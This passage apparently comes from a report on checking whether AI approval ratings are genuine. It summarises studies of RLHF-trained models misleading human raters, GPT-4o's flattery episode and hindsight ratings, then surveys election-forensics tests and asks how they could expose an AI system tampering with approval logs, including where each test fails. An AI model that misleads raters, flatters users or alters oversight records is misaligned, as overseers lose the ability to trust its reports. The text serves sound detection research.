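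Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback could have this effect. They trained small language models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages. For the passage questions, they used two reward models, one trained for the task and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more money for correct judgments. Training raised approval in all three cases but barely improved correctness.

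| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Later work casts doubt on whether normal training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found what they consider major bugs in the code. They write in their full account on ICLR Blogposts that training cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true.

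Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original results still show that people can approve of more answers without the answers getting better, but those results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training causes this.

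In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explains in *expanding on sycophancy* that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but favourable ratings from users persuaded OpenAI to release it.

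A forecaster that shares the raters' weaknesses will also predict approval for misleading answers, and different language models often make the same errors. A more skilful forecaster doesn't solve the problem, because one that predicts raters' decisions perfectly will predict that they approve a convincing wrong answer, and the gap will be zero.

To expose misleading answers, the forecaster has to predict what raters would decide if they knew the facts. It needs information the raters lack, such as the source documents or a full set of program tests. Even then, an honest system will produce a gap, because raters make mistakes. In one case, Wen and colleagues' judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before training began. The company should therefore look for an increase in the gap over its usual level. If 3,000 of its 10,000 answers were wrong, an increase in the acceptance rate for wrong answers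 from 41% to 65% would add about 720 approvals.

Checking the records would not help, because each rater did approve of the answer. Raters may also confirm a record that is wrong. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. If raters reviewing an approval log noticed alterations at the same rate, they would find about 27 of 300 altered rows. A company should therefore ask raters to judge the answer again without showing them the recorded value.

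### Asking again when the outcome is known

Some misleading answers become obvious with time. A customer told that a refund will arrive within five days may be pleased until it fails to arrive. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train shopping assistants. They simulated the outcome of a purchase before collecting the rating, because someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. The simulation didn't depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating could not improve the simulated outcome. Another language model supplied the ratings used for training.

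The researchers then had 200 people shop with either this assistant or one trained on immediate ratings. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
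| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who chose to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differed, so a forecast of them could have been accurate for both assistants without revealing anything. The second ratings differed clearly between the two. A company could ask a random sample of customers to rate an answer again a week or two later. A large drop in approval would suggest that the original answers had been misleading, even if the log was accurate.

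This is only a partial remedy. Some consequences take years to appear or are hard to trace to an answer, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations may not capture complex, multi-stage situations. In the study, customers who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating. A later rating can also fall because of bad luck, and it needs the same protection as the first.

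### Causes, patterns and checks

| Cause | Pattern in the gap | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' standards change | Usually a slow drift, down if raters become stricter and up if they become more lenient | See whether approval of protected reference items drifts in the same way |
| The group of raters changes | A shift when people join or leave | Calculate the gap only for raters who stayed throughout |
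| Only some people respond | A shift in either direction, possibly with no change in the number of ratings | Contact a random sample of people who didn't respond |
| The mix of tasks changes | A shift in the average, with little change within each type of task | Calculate the gap separately for each type |
| The rating page or software changes | A sudden jump when the change takes effect | Keep some raters on the old page; run saved button presses through both versions of the software |
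| The AI system improves | A positive gap, usually starting with a new version | Compare old and new answers blind on a protected system; measure accuracy on tasks with known answers |
| The AI system inflates recorded approval | A positive gap, unless something offsets it | Have raters judge a random sample of the same answers on a protected system |
| The forecaster learned from inflated records | Little or no gap | Compare its forecasts with those of a model trained on protected judgments |
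| Opposite changes cancel out | No gap in the average, but sometimes gaps within groups | Calculate the gap for each kind of answer; use protected reference items |
| Misleading answers win real approval | No gap if the forecaster expects raters to be fooled or is fooled too | Collect ratings in hindsight; check answers against facts that raters didn't have |

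## Election forensics: tests that use only the reported counts

Elections often have no independent forecast to compare with the result, especially in countries with few polls or observers. Election forensics instead looks for signs of fraud in the official results, such as each candidate's votes and the turnout at every polling station. It replaces the forecast with an assumption about what honest results look like. If the results depart from that assumption, the cause may be fraud or a mistaken assumption, just as a gap between predicted and recorded approval may come from corrupted records or forecast error.

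Tests that use only the reported counts are cheap and can cover places that observers can't reach. *A Guide to Election Forensics* (Hicken and Mebane, 2017), written for the US Agency for International Development, lists coverage of every contest in every locality as a main advantage. But the tests depend on knowing what honest results look like, which is difficult.

### Second digits and Benford's law

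In many collections of numbers, such as town populations or company sales, low digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected frequencies. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. For example, an investment that doubles every year takes a year to grow from $100 to $200 but less than two months to grow from $900 to $1,000, so a monthly record of its value will contain many more numbers starting with 1 than with 9.

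Vote counts rarely follow the law in their first digits. If two candidates split the vote fairly evenly in precincts (local voting districts) of about 1,000 voters, most of their counts will begin with 4, 5 or 6. The political scientist Walter Mebane therefore looked at second digits, and Mebane (2006), in *Election Forensics*, applied the test to American presidential elections. Under Benford's law, the probability that the second digit is *d* is

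*P*(*d*) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10*k* + *d*))

where the sum runs over the possible first digits, *k* = 1 to 9. For a second digit of 0, this is log₁₀(11/10 × 21/20 × … × 91/90), or 0.120. The full set of frequencies is:

| Second digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 12.0% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.5% |

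Under Benford's law, the average second digit is 4.187, compared with 4.5 if all ten digits were equally common. With 1,000 precincts, the standard error of the average is about 0.09, so a test at the 1% level flags an average below 3.95 or above 4.42. If officials invented every count and made all second digits equally common, the test would catch them about 80% of the time. This calculation assumes that honest counts follow Benford's law and invented ones don't.

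### Fair elections that fail, fraudulent ones that pass

Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, checked that assumption with simulated elections. Each had 1,000 districts, where voters held positions on two issues and chose the candidate whose positions were closer to their own. To simulate fraud, they moved between 0% and 30% of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. They tested each candidate's counts separately at the 1% level.

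| Simulated districts | Fair counts flagged | Fraudulent counts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 80 of 102 (78%) | 72 of 102 (71%) |
| Varying in size | 57 of 170 (34%) | 68 of 170 (40%) |

If fair counts followed Benford's law, the test would have flagged about 1% of them. When districts varied in size, which is more realistic, the test was only 1.2 times as likely to flag fraudulent counts as fair ones, so a flag raises the odds of fraud by only 20%.

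The test also did badly on real fraud. After the November vote in Ukraine's 2004 presidential runoff, an official in the president's office testified that 1.1 million votes for Viktor Yanukovich had appeared in the electoral commission's public count but not on the president's computers. The Supreme Court ordered a new vote, held in December under much closer observation. The second digits of the turnout figures averaged 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December, so the fraudulent vote fitted Benford's law better. Chance could explain that difference, since the standard error with only 755 counties is about 0.10, but the test still failed to detect more than a million false votes.

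In Ukraine's 2007 parliamentary election, according to Deckert and colleagues, officials in the Donetsk region moved between 100,000 and 160,000 votes from the Party of Regions to the Socialists. These votes made up as much as 80% of the Socialists' official total there, but 5% to 10% of the support for the Party of Regions. The second digits of the Socialists' vote counts averaged 4.08, close enough to the expected 4.187 for chance to explain the difference, while those of the Party of Regions averaged 3.66, much too low for chance to explain.

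In his reply, *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, Mebane (2011) agreed that an average second digit different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud, but he objected to how Deckert and colleagues had reached that conclusion. Their simulation used normal distributions, which don't generally produce Benford's second digits, so the test was bound to fail. He also said they had not shown that their simulated votes resembled those in any real election. Some of their simulated precincts had 10,000 or 20,000 voters, far more than real ones, and their 2004 data from Ukraine covered whole counties.

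Precinct size seems to matter little. In simulated districts whose sizes varied around an average of 1,000 voters, the test flagged 37% of fair counts and 44% of fraudulent ones, almost the same ratio as before. The simulations' lack of realism is a more serious objection, but it also applies to simulations that favour digit tests. *Election Fraud* (Medzihorsky, 2015) notes that there is little evidence that simulated clean elections in this field resemble real ones.

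Mebane argues that the expected digits depend on the political setting, including strategic voting, where people vote for a candidate with a better chance instead of the one they like most. The mean second digit of presidential vote counts in Los Angeles was far from 4.187 in both 2000 and 2004, and he says that no reasonable person believes massive fraud went unnoticed there. On this view, fraud would appear as a departure from what is normal for that kind of election. That is more plausible, but the test then needs more information than the counts, which removes its main advantage.

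### Claims about the 2020 US election

After the 2020 presidential election, people claimed that Joe Biden's precinct totals were fraudulent because their first digits did not follow Benford's law. Chance's *Benford's Law and County-Level Votes in US Presidential Elections* explains that numbers generally need to span several orders of magnitude for the law to apply. Precinct totals do not, unlike the populations of Pennsylvania towns, which range from 10 to about 1.5 million. Kossovsky and Miller, in *Report on Benford's Law Analysis of 2020 Presidential Election Data*, give an example of totals ranging from 525 to 1,360, so none can begin with 2, 3 or 4. They found no sign of fraud in the data they examined.

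Physics World's *Benford's law and the 2020 US presidential election* reports that Mebane also found no irregularities when he applied second-digit and other tests to the precinct counts from Chicago, Milwaukee and two other counties named in the claims. Passing second-digit tests is weak evidence that a count is right, because they can miss large frauds. Honest precinct totals would not follow the first-digit law either, which is a stronger answer to the claims.

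Other statistical claims about the 2020 election had similar flaws. *No evidence for systematic voter fraud* (Eggers, Garro and Grimmer, 2021) examined an expert report that advocates for Donald Trump cited as showing a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that Biden had won legitimately. The report tested whether Biden and Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate in 2016, had the same expected number of votes in a state. In Arizona, the difference was 477 standard errors. When Eggers and colleagues applied the test to elections since 1960, it rejected the null hypothesis in 1,488 of 1,498 cases, so the report's tiny p-values showed only that elections differ from each other.

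Another claim concerned Michigan, where voters can tick one box to support all of a party's candidates or choose candidates individually. A popular video showed Trump's share of the individual votes minus his share of the party-line votes. The difference fell as his party-line share rose, and the video presented this as evidence that machines had switched votes.

Eggers and colleagues show that this slope is normal. If two shares are imperfect measures of the same support, a precinct with an unusually high value for one tends to have a less extreme value for the other, an effect called regression to the mean. They found a statistically significant slope of the same kind in 29 of 35 Alabama counties in the 2008 election, in which nobody suspected fraud.

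### Last digits

The final digit of a large vote count is nearly random, because small accidents decide whether a candidate gets 271 votes or 278. Each digit from 0 to 9 should therefore appear in the final position about 10% of the time. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, prove that this holds for a wide range of distributions. The main exceptions are data with many one- or two-digit counts and counts that cluster in a narrow range, with a standard deviation below about 10.

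People who invent numbers tend not to produce random digits. Beber and Scacco describe an experiment in which 458 students each wrote down 25 supposedly random digits. About 70% of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row, whereas only 8% of random sequences would lack a repeat.

In Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, which the researchers used as a clean baseline, all ten final digits were about equally common. In returns from Plateau state in Nigeria's 2003 presidential election, far too many counts ended in 0. A clean election would produce final digits this uneven in the total vote counts less than 0.01% of the time.

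Beber and Scacco consider fraud more likely than officials rounding the totals to save effort. Rounding would often have left the parties' votes not adding up to the reported total, but the wards with many such errors were generally not the ones with suspicious digits.

The Nigerian evidence does not support every part of the theory. Without the zeros, the final digits were not significantly uneven (p = 0.11), and the expected shortage of repeated digits did not appear. The test can also detect only numbers that people make up. The last digits will look normal if officials stuff a ballot box and then count it correctly, or if a computer generates the false numbers at random.

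### Turnout and vote share

Ballot stuffing leaves a different pattern, because it raises turnout and the winner's share together. Suppose 600 of a polling station's 1,000 registered voters cast ballots, 300 of them for the governing party. If officials add 200 ballots for that party, turnout rises from 60% to 80% and the party's share from 50% to 62.5%. If this happens at many stations, the points on a plot of vote share against turnout will spread towards the corner where both are high.

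Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, used this pattern to estimate how widespread fraud was. Their method works as follows:

1. For each polling station or small district, draw an honest turnout and vote share from bell curves fitted to the main cluster of real results.
2. In a fraction *f*ᵢ of places, move some ballots from non-voters and the opposition to the winner. This is incremental fraud.
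3. In a fraction *f*ₑ of places, move almost all of them. This is extreme fraud.
4. Try many combinations of *f*ᵢ and *f*ₑ, and keep the one that best reproduces the real results.

| Election | Places with incremental fraud | Places with extreme fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2011 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia, 2012 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0% |

The estimates for the other eight countries were zero or close to it. Two of them had unusual patterns with innocent explanations. Canada's results formed two clusters because Quebec votes differently from English-speaking Canada, and controversy over the True Finns party had affected turnout in Finland. Klimek and colleagues accept that such differences can affect the estimate of incremental fraud, but argue they can't explain extreme fraud. In Russia in 2011, about 3,000 places with turnout near 100% gave every vote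 to the governing party.

The test raised no false alarms in nine presumably clean countries, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A test that wrongly flagged one clean election in five would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of the nine.

In Turkey, the same kind of test gave different results for votes in 2017 and 2023. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) estimated incremental fraud at 5.8% of polling stations, with a standard error of 1.9 points. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) found no significant sign of ballot stuffing in that year's election. This suggests that the 2017 result was not due only to permanent differences between Turkish regions, although voting habits could also have changed.

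Ordinary differences between groups of voters can produce the same pattern as ballot stuffing. If a party's supporters are more likely to vote, its share will be higher where turnout is higher. The test can also miss fraud that leaves turnout unchanged, such as the transfer of votes in Donetsk.

### Estimating the number of fraudulent votes

A mixture model treats the results as coming from several hidden groups of polling stations. In election forensics, these are stations with no fraud, incremental fraud and extreme fraud. The model estimates the size of each group, the typical results within it, and the probability that each polling station belongs to it. Hicken and Mebane describe a model that uses vote counts, turnout and valid ballots to estimate how often fraud occurred and how large it was.

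Analysts can use such estimates to calculate an expected number of fraudulent votes. Suppose a model gives a station an 80% chance of incremental fraud and estimates that this fraud would have added 100 votes. The station then contributes 80 votes to the expected total. But the total depends heavily on what the model assumes about clean stations. If a party has strongholds with high turnout that don't fit the clean group, the model may count their real votes as fraudulent.

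Hicken and Mebane say that their software estimates the probability that an anomaly is due to fraud and not to cultural or political influences. Mebane was more cautious a year later, warning in Scientific American's *What Does a Crooked Election Look Like?* (2018) that strategic behaviour or "normal politics" can produce many irregular-looking patterns, and that the tests can't show why a pattern is unusual. For example, supporters of a small party might switch to the governing party in close districts to keep out a rival. If the close contests also attracted more voters, turnout and the governing party's share would rise together, as they do with ballot stuffing.

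### Unknown error rates

Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018) assessed these methods for the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. In *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, they concluded that the tests have unknown rates of false positives and false negatives. A p-value is correct only if the model of clean elections is correct, and there is no "physics" of voting behaviour against which to check the model. They say that an anomaly can complement other evidence but never directly prove an irregularity, and that the absence of anomalies does not show that an election was clean.

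Running many tests on one election makes a false alarm more likely, as testing a log every week does, especially if someone chooses the tests after seeing the results. Hicken and Mebane argue that fraud is more likely when more tests show anomalies, but Bochsler and colleagues point out that a single political difference between districts can affect several tests. Agreement between the tests may therefore add little evidence of fraud, just as agreement between language models may add little when they make the same errors.

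People who commit fraud can also learn which tests to expect. Bochsler and colleagues describe Russian election results whose average second and last digits matched their expected values almost perfectly. Mebane and Kirill Kalinin thought the match was too good to be natural and suspected it was a deliberate signature. They may be right, but if both a poor fit and an excellent fit can count as evidence of fraud, investigators need to set the limits for each before they see the data.

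### Agreement with other evidence

Some forensic tests have nevertheless agreed with outside evidence. Ukraine's two runoffs in 2004 allow an unusually good comparison because the same candidates faced the same voters a few weeks apart. Deckert and colleagues report that tests based on turnout, last digits and the flow of votes between elections indicated between 1.5 and 3 million suspect votes in November and essentially none in December. Beber and Scacco found suspicious last digits in Senegal's 2007 presidential election, which observers had also doubted, but not in the 2000 election.

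*A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) compares statistical results in more detail with recorded evidence of fraud, or of its absence, for every polling station in the municipal elections it covers. The two largely agreed, although it sometimes took several tests to reveal fraud that officials had tried to disguise. The study also analysed observers' records of the order in which votes came up during counting. This order can help reveal fraud because ballots inserted as a bundle may still be together during the count.

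Levin and Alvarez, in *Introduction to the Virtual Issue*, describe how Francisco Cantú and Sebastián Saiegh trained a program on simulated elections and then applied it to elections in Buenos Aires province from 1931 to 1941. The program found signs of manipulation consistent with fraud allegations from the time.

Most of these researchers studied elections in which they already suspected fraud. Their results show that the tests can detect some frauds, but provide less evidence of how often the tests would raise false alarms in ordinary elections.

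A local comparison can reduce that uncertainty. Bochsler and colleagues describe a study of a referendum in which some municipalities had broken the rules by destroying ballots before a recount. The researchers tested these municipalities separately from those that had followed the rules. If anomalies appear only where there were known violations, local voting habits are a less likely explanation.

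### Looking for patterns in an approval log

Digit tests are of little use on an approval log, because each row holds only a 0 or a 1. Weekly totals for each rater have more digits but are still unsuitable. Suppose 50 raters each make 200 judgments a week and approve of 70% of the answers. If the judgments are independent, the standard deviation of their totals is √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5, which is below Beber and Scacco's rough minimum of 10. An AI system that changes individual rows also doesn't have to invent totals, because ordinary software adds up the altered rows.

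The relationship between turnout and vote share has a closer equivalent when customers choose whether to rate an answer. Suppose 500 of 1,000 customers respond and 300 of them approve. Adding 100 false approvals raises the apparent response rate from 50% to 60% and approval from 60% to 67%. A company could plot the two rates for different groups of customers and look for a smear towards high values of both. But satisfied customers may respond more often, which would produce the same pattern. The response rate also wouldn't change if the tampering turned rejections into approvals, or if the ratings came from paid raters who have to rate every answer.

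A long run of approvals is another possible clue, since a program that alters a block of rows may leave one. Long runs also occur by chance. If approval is 70% and the judgments are independent, a weekly log of 10,000 rows will contain about two runs of at least 20 approvals, but a run of at least 30 should appear only about once in 15 weeks. A batch of easy questions, or a rater who presses approve without reading, could make such runs more frequent.

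Sudden changes during the day may also be worth checking. In Donetsk in 2007, the flow of results stopped in the late afternoon, then resumed with improbably high support for the Socialists. A similar jump in an approval log might mark the time when a system gained access to the server. But with about 60 judgments an hour, the hourly approval rate has a standard error of about six points, and a test at the 5% level would flag about eight of the week's 168 hours by chance alone. A switch to raters in another time zone or to different kinds of questions could cause larger changes.

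The mistake about Michigan's votes is also easy to repeat with an approval log, because either tampering or random forecast errors can produce a gap that shrinks as the forecast rises. If a system turned one rejection in ten into an approval, recorded approval would exceed the forecast by about eight points on average for answers with a 20% forecast and by two points for those with an 80% forecast. Random errors in the forecasts produce a similar slope through regression to the mean, even if every recorded value is correct. To tell the two apart, the company needs to know how steep the slope is in weeks without tampering.

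Clean weeks can supply a baseline for the other patterns too. A company can also test its methods more directly than election researchers can, by altering some rows in a copy of a clean week's log and checking whether a test detects the change. Running the same test on many unaltered logs estimates its false positive rate. The detection rate will apply only to tampering that resembles the planted changes. Without such a trial, neither rate is known, and an odd pattern would be a good reason to ask raters about the affected rows but not enough to conclude that anyone had altered them.

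## Exit polls, early counts and quick counts: results against an independent estimate

Observers who want more evidence than odd patterns in the reported counts can compare the reported election result with an independent estimate. They can get this estimate by asking people how they voted, projecting the result from early returns, or collecting the counts from a random sample of polling stations. Such comparisons have detected real fraud, but they have also produced serious false alarms.

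### How exit polls go wrong

In an exit poll, interviewers question voters as they leave a polling place. Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International's *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (2005) describes the poll that the two firms ran for six American news organisations. They sent interviewers to 1,480 polling places. Each interviewer approached voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth person, and asked them to fill in a questionnaire. On average, 53% of the selected voters filled it in.

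A low response rate does no harm if both sides' voters respond equally often. Suppose a share *a* of voters chose candidate A. If A's voters take part at rate *r*₁ and everyone else at rate *r*₂, then

A's share in the poll = *ar*₁ / (*ar*₁ + (1 − *a*)*r*₂)

If the two rates are equal, they cancel out and the poll gives the right answer. But suppose the vote is tied, and 56% of A's voters take part compared with 50% of B's. The poll will then show A ahead by 52.8% to 47.2%, a false lead of 5.7 points that interviewing more people won't remove.

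Interviewers recorded the approximate age, race and sex of voters who refused to be interviewed, and the pollsters adjusted for these. The adjustment helps if, for example, older people refuse more often, but not if one candidate's supporters are more reluctant than the other's among people of the same age, race and sex.

### The United States in 2004

The national exit poll showed John Kerry beating George W. Bush 51% to 48%. Bush won the official popular vote by 2.5 points, so the two margins differed by 5.5 points. The poll overstated Kerry's vote by more than one standard error in 26 states, and Bush's in four. Some people took these discrepancies as evidence of rigged voting machines.

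The pollsters first checked whether they had chosen unrepresentative precincts. They replaced the voters' answers with the official returns from the same precincts, and the resulting estimates were off by only 0.43 points on average, in Bush's favour. The error therefore arose within the precincts, where the poll overstated Kerry's margin by an average of 6.5 points. This check can't separate polling error from fraud, because false returns spread evenly across the country would produce the same result.

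Chance could not explain the gap. The sampling error on the margin was about 10.3 points in a typical precinct, which made single-precinct comparisons almost useless, but only about 0.3 points over 1,460 precincts. The gap was about 24 times the smaller figure, so either the poll had a systematic error or the count was wrong.

Several findings point to the poll:

- **Voting equipment.** The gap was about as large in precincts with punch cards as in those with touch screens or optical scanners, and larger in those with mechanical machines. Rigged electronic machines should have produced the opposite pattern.
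- **Interviewers' instructions.** The gap averaged 3.9 points where interviewers had to approach every voter and 10.5 points where they had to approach every tenth. An interviewer who skips most voters has more freedom to choose the friendlier ones. Busy polling places may differ in other ways, but fraud has no obvious reason to follow the interviewers' instructions.
- **Earlier polls.** Estimates from polls taken before the election overstated Kerry's margin by an average of 2.0 points per state, compared with 5.0 for the exit polls. At 4:30 on election day, the pollsters warned their clients to expect sizeable errors in nine states because the exit polls disagreed with these estimates.

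The exit polls also had a history of error in the same direction. They had overstated the Democrat's margin within precincts by 2.2 points in 1988, 5.0 in 1992, 2.2 in 1996 and 1.8 in 2000. These elections can serve as a baseline, like clean weeks in an approval log. Their average error was 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If such errors follow a bell curve, a new error of at least 6.5 points would occur by chance about 6% of the time, after allowing for the small sample of four elections. A gap that would look impossible if sampling were the only source of error is therefore unusual but possible given the polls' record.

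The pollsters concluded that Kerry's voters had probably been more willing to take part. They calculated that response rates of 56% for his voters and 50% for Bush's would account for the whole error within precincts. But nobody measured these rates, since interviewers can't know how people who refuse have voted. The pollsters chose the rates to fit the error, so they show only that a modest difference in willingness would be enough to explain it.

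Critics attacked this weakness. *Statisticians Refute 'Explanation' of Exit Poll*, a press release from the campaign group USCountVotes published by Scoop, presents a study by academics from several American universities who rejected polling error as the cause of the gap. The group's vice president, Bruce O'Dell, reasonably called for more data and open scientific debate, but the study's objections don't explain why the gap grew when interviewers had to skip more voters. The exit poll was probably a false alarm, although it can't rule out fraud on a smaller scale.

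Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison also needs the poll data from before the pollsters adjusted it to match the official returns. They made this adjustment to their final data, as they had after earlier elections, because their clients wanted to know how different groups had voted. The adjusted data will agree with the count whether or not the count is honest.

Election Updates' *Media exit polls, election analytics, and conspiracy theories* argues that media exit polls were never designed to detect fraud. It recommends using surveys, post-election audits and forensic analysis of the returns together to decide where to investigate further.

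### Georgia in 2024

Exit polls for Georgia's parliamentary election in October 2024 differed so much that whether the official count looked suspicious depended on which poll it was compared with. Officially, the governing party, Georgian Dream, won about 54% of the vote. Edison Research, the successor to one of the firms behind the 2004 American poll, put the party's share at 41%, and HarrisX put it at 42%. Both firms were polling for opposition-leaning television channels, though not the same one. GORBI, polling for a channel that supported the government, put it at 56%.

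Edison said the 13-point difference was too large for normal variation to explain and that it suggested local manipulation of the vote. Opposition parties and the president, Salome Zourabichvili, rejected the result. The election commission replied that the vote had been free and fair. It recounted ballots from a random sample of polling stations in each district and reported no significant change.

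The recount can test only some of the allegations. It can reveal a false total, but it can't detect repeat voting or pressure on voters, because those ballots are in the box like any others. International observers reported pressure on voters and breaches of ballot secrecy, but we can't tell from their reports how many votes this changed.

If refusals alone explain Edison's figure and 70% of other voters took part, the formula above implies that only about 41% of Georgian Dream's supporters did. That is a far larger difference than the one needed in the United States, between 56% and 50%. It isn't impossible, since government supporters may avoid an interviewer who works for an opposition channel. But frightened opposition voters might also refuse or lie, which would push the error the other way. The gap is good reason for suspicion, but how much of it came from fraud remains unresolved.

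### Projections from early returns

People who project a result from early returns assume that the remaining votes will resemble those already counted. Votes rarely arrive in random order, so this assumption can mislead them. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022) call the resulting illusion the "early-count mirage" in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, Fernando Haddad won 27% of the first 93% of votes counted but more than 43% of the rest.

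The direction of the shift can depend on when the rules allow postal ballots to be processed. In the 2020 US election, these ballots leaned towards Joe Biden. North Carolina processed them in advance, so Biden led early in the evening and then fell behind. Pennsylvania didn't start processing them until election day, and Biden didn't take the lead there until 61 hours after the polls closed. The order of counting had made such late shifts predictable, but Donald Trump cited them as evidence of theft.

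A projection can also go wrong through simple mistakes. In Honduras in 2017, the challenger led by five points with 57% of the vote counted and eventually lost by 1.3. An analyst for the Organization of American States (OAS), which had observed the election, reported that the same collapse appeared in all 18 of the country's departments. Idrobo and colleagues found that the departments' graphs were identical in shape and scale. The analyst seems to have plotted the national trend 18 times by mistake. There were other reasons to doubt that election, so the error doesn't show that it was clean.

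### Bolivia in 2019

President Evo Morales was seeking a fourth term in Bolivia's October 2019 election. With 47% of the vote, he needed a lead of more than ten points to avoid a second round. On election night, with about 84% of the votes in the preliminary count, he led Carlos Mesa by 7.87 points. The electoral authority then stopped publishing results for nearly 24 hours. When it resumed, Morales led by just over ten points, and his final lead was 10.57 points.

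The OAS expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change in trend. It later claimed in an audit that Morales's share had jumped after 95% of the preliminary count, and that he could not have won outright without that jump.

If Morales led by 7.87 points in the first 84% of votes, he needed a lead of about 21 points among the rest to lead by ten overall. He got about 25. The late votes were not a random sample; if they had been, a shift this large would be astonishing.

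In Bolivia, voters chosen at random from those registered at each booth count the ballots. Voting and counting tend to take a little longer in areas with less education, where Morales was more popular. Small delays mattered because 97% of booths sent in their results between 4:30 and 9:00 p.m. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of reporting order. Morales's average lead rose from near zero at the booths that reported early to about 40 points at those that reported last. Much of this trend disappeared when Idrobo and colleagues accounted for education, region and how rural an area was.

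The interruption could also create a jump. Operators at polling places sent photographs of the tally sheets to a central office, where staff picked sheets at random from those waiting and checked them. Suppose a candidate's share rises steadily from 30% on the first sheet to arrive to 70% on the last. If staff keep up with the first half and then stop for the night, the last sheets they check will have about 50% for him. The rest arrive overnight. If staff then draw from these at random, the next sheets will average 60%, a jump of ten points without any fraud.

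A jump did occur after the overnight pause, but the OAS reported one at a different point, three minutes before the pause began. Idrobo and colleagues traced the reported jump to how the OAS drew its trend line. The OAS divided the data at the 95% mark and averaged neighbouring points on each side. Morales's share was rising, so the average just before the mark, which used only earlier points, came out too low, and the average just after it, which used only later points, came out too high. This method can turn a smooth slope into a step. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the step disappeared.

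They also found that the OAS had left out the 4.4% of tally sheets that never entered the preliminary count, although it said it had included them. In a graph of the separate official count, the OAS had mistakenly sorted the times alphabetically, so that 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m. Putting them in chronological order removed a supposed surge in the last 5% of the votes.

In a more careful test, the estimated jump at the 95% mark was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. That interval includes zero but also jumps of several points, so the test can't rule out tampering with the late votes. Idrobo and colleagues claim only that fraud isn't needed to explain the trend.

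Other researchers defended the fraud claim. One argued that the late change did suggest irregularities "or worse", and disputed an earlier analysis that had found no evidence of fraud (Good Authority, *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why*). Escobari and Hoover (2020), in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, compared results from before and after the interruption and estimated that fraud had increased Morales's vote and reduced Mesa's. One version of their test compared booths in the same precinct, which should remove most differences between neighbourhoods. Idrobo and colleagues replied that late-reporting booths favoured Morales slightly even within precincts, and that the difference between results before and after the interruption vanished once they accounted for this steady trend. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024) were still contesting such claims in *On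 Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*.

The OAS also had evidence that did not depend on the timing of votes. According to DW's *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging* (2019), the OAS's final report described "malicious manipulation" and alleged the use of a hidden computer server. Morales rejected the allegations as politically motivated. According to CEPR's *Preliminary analysis of the findings of the final report on the OAS*, a critique from a Washington think tank, the auditors examined 4,692 tally sheets with especially strong support for Morales and identified 226 that shared their handwriting with another sheet from the same voting centre. This suggests that people broke the rules, but not necessarily that they changed any votes. Without a similar check of other sheets, it is also hard to know whether 226 is unusual.

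The EU Election Expert Mission's *Bolivia 2019 Final Report* supports a middle position. The mission found many faulty results forms and some polling stations with 100% turnout, and criticised the authorities for not annulling any results. It thought poor training or deliberate manipulation might explain the faulty forms. Mebane (2019) applied a statistical model of fraud to the ballot boxes and estimated that fraudulent votes had not decided the result.

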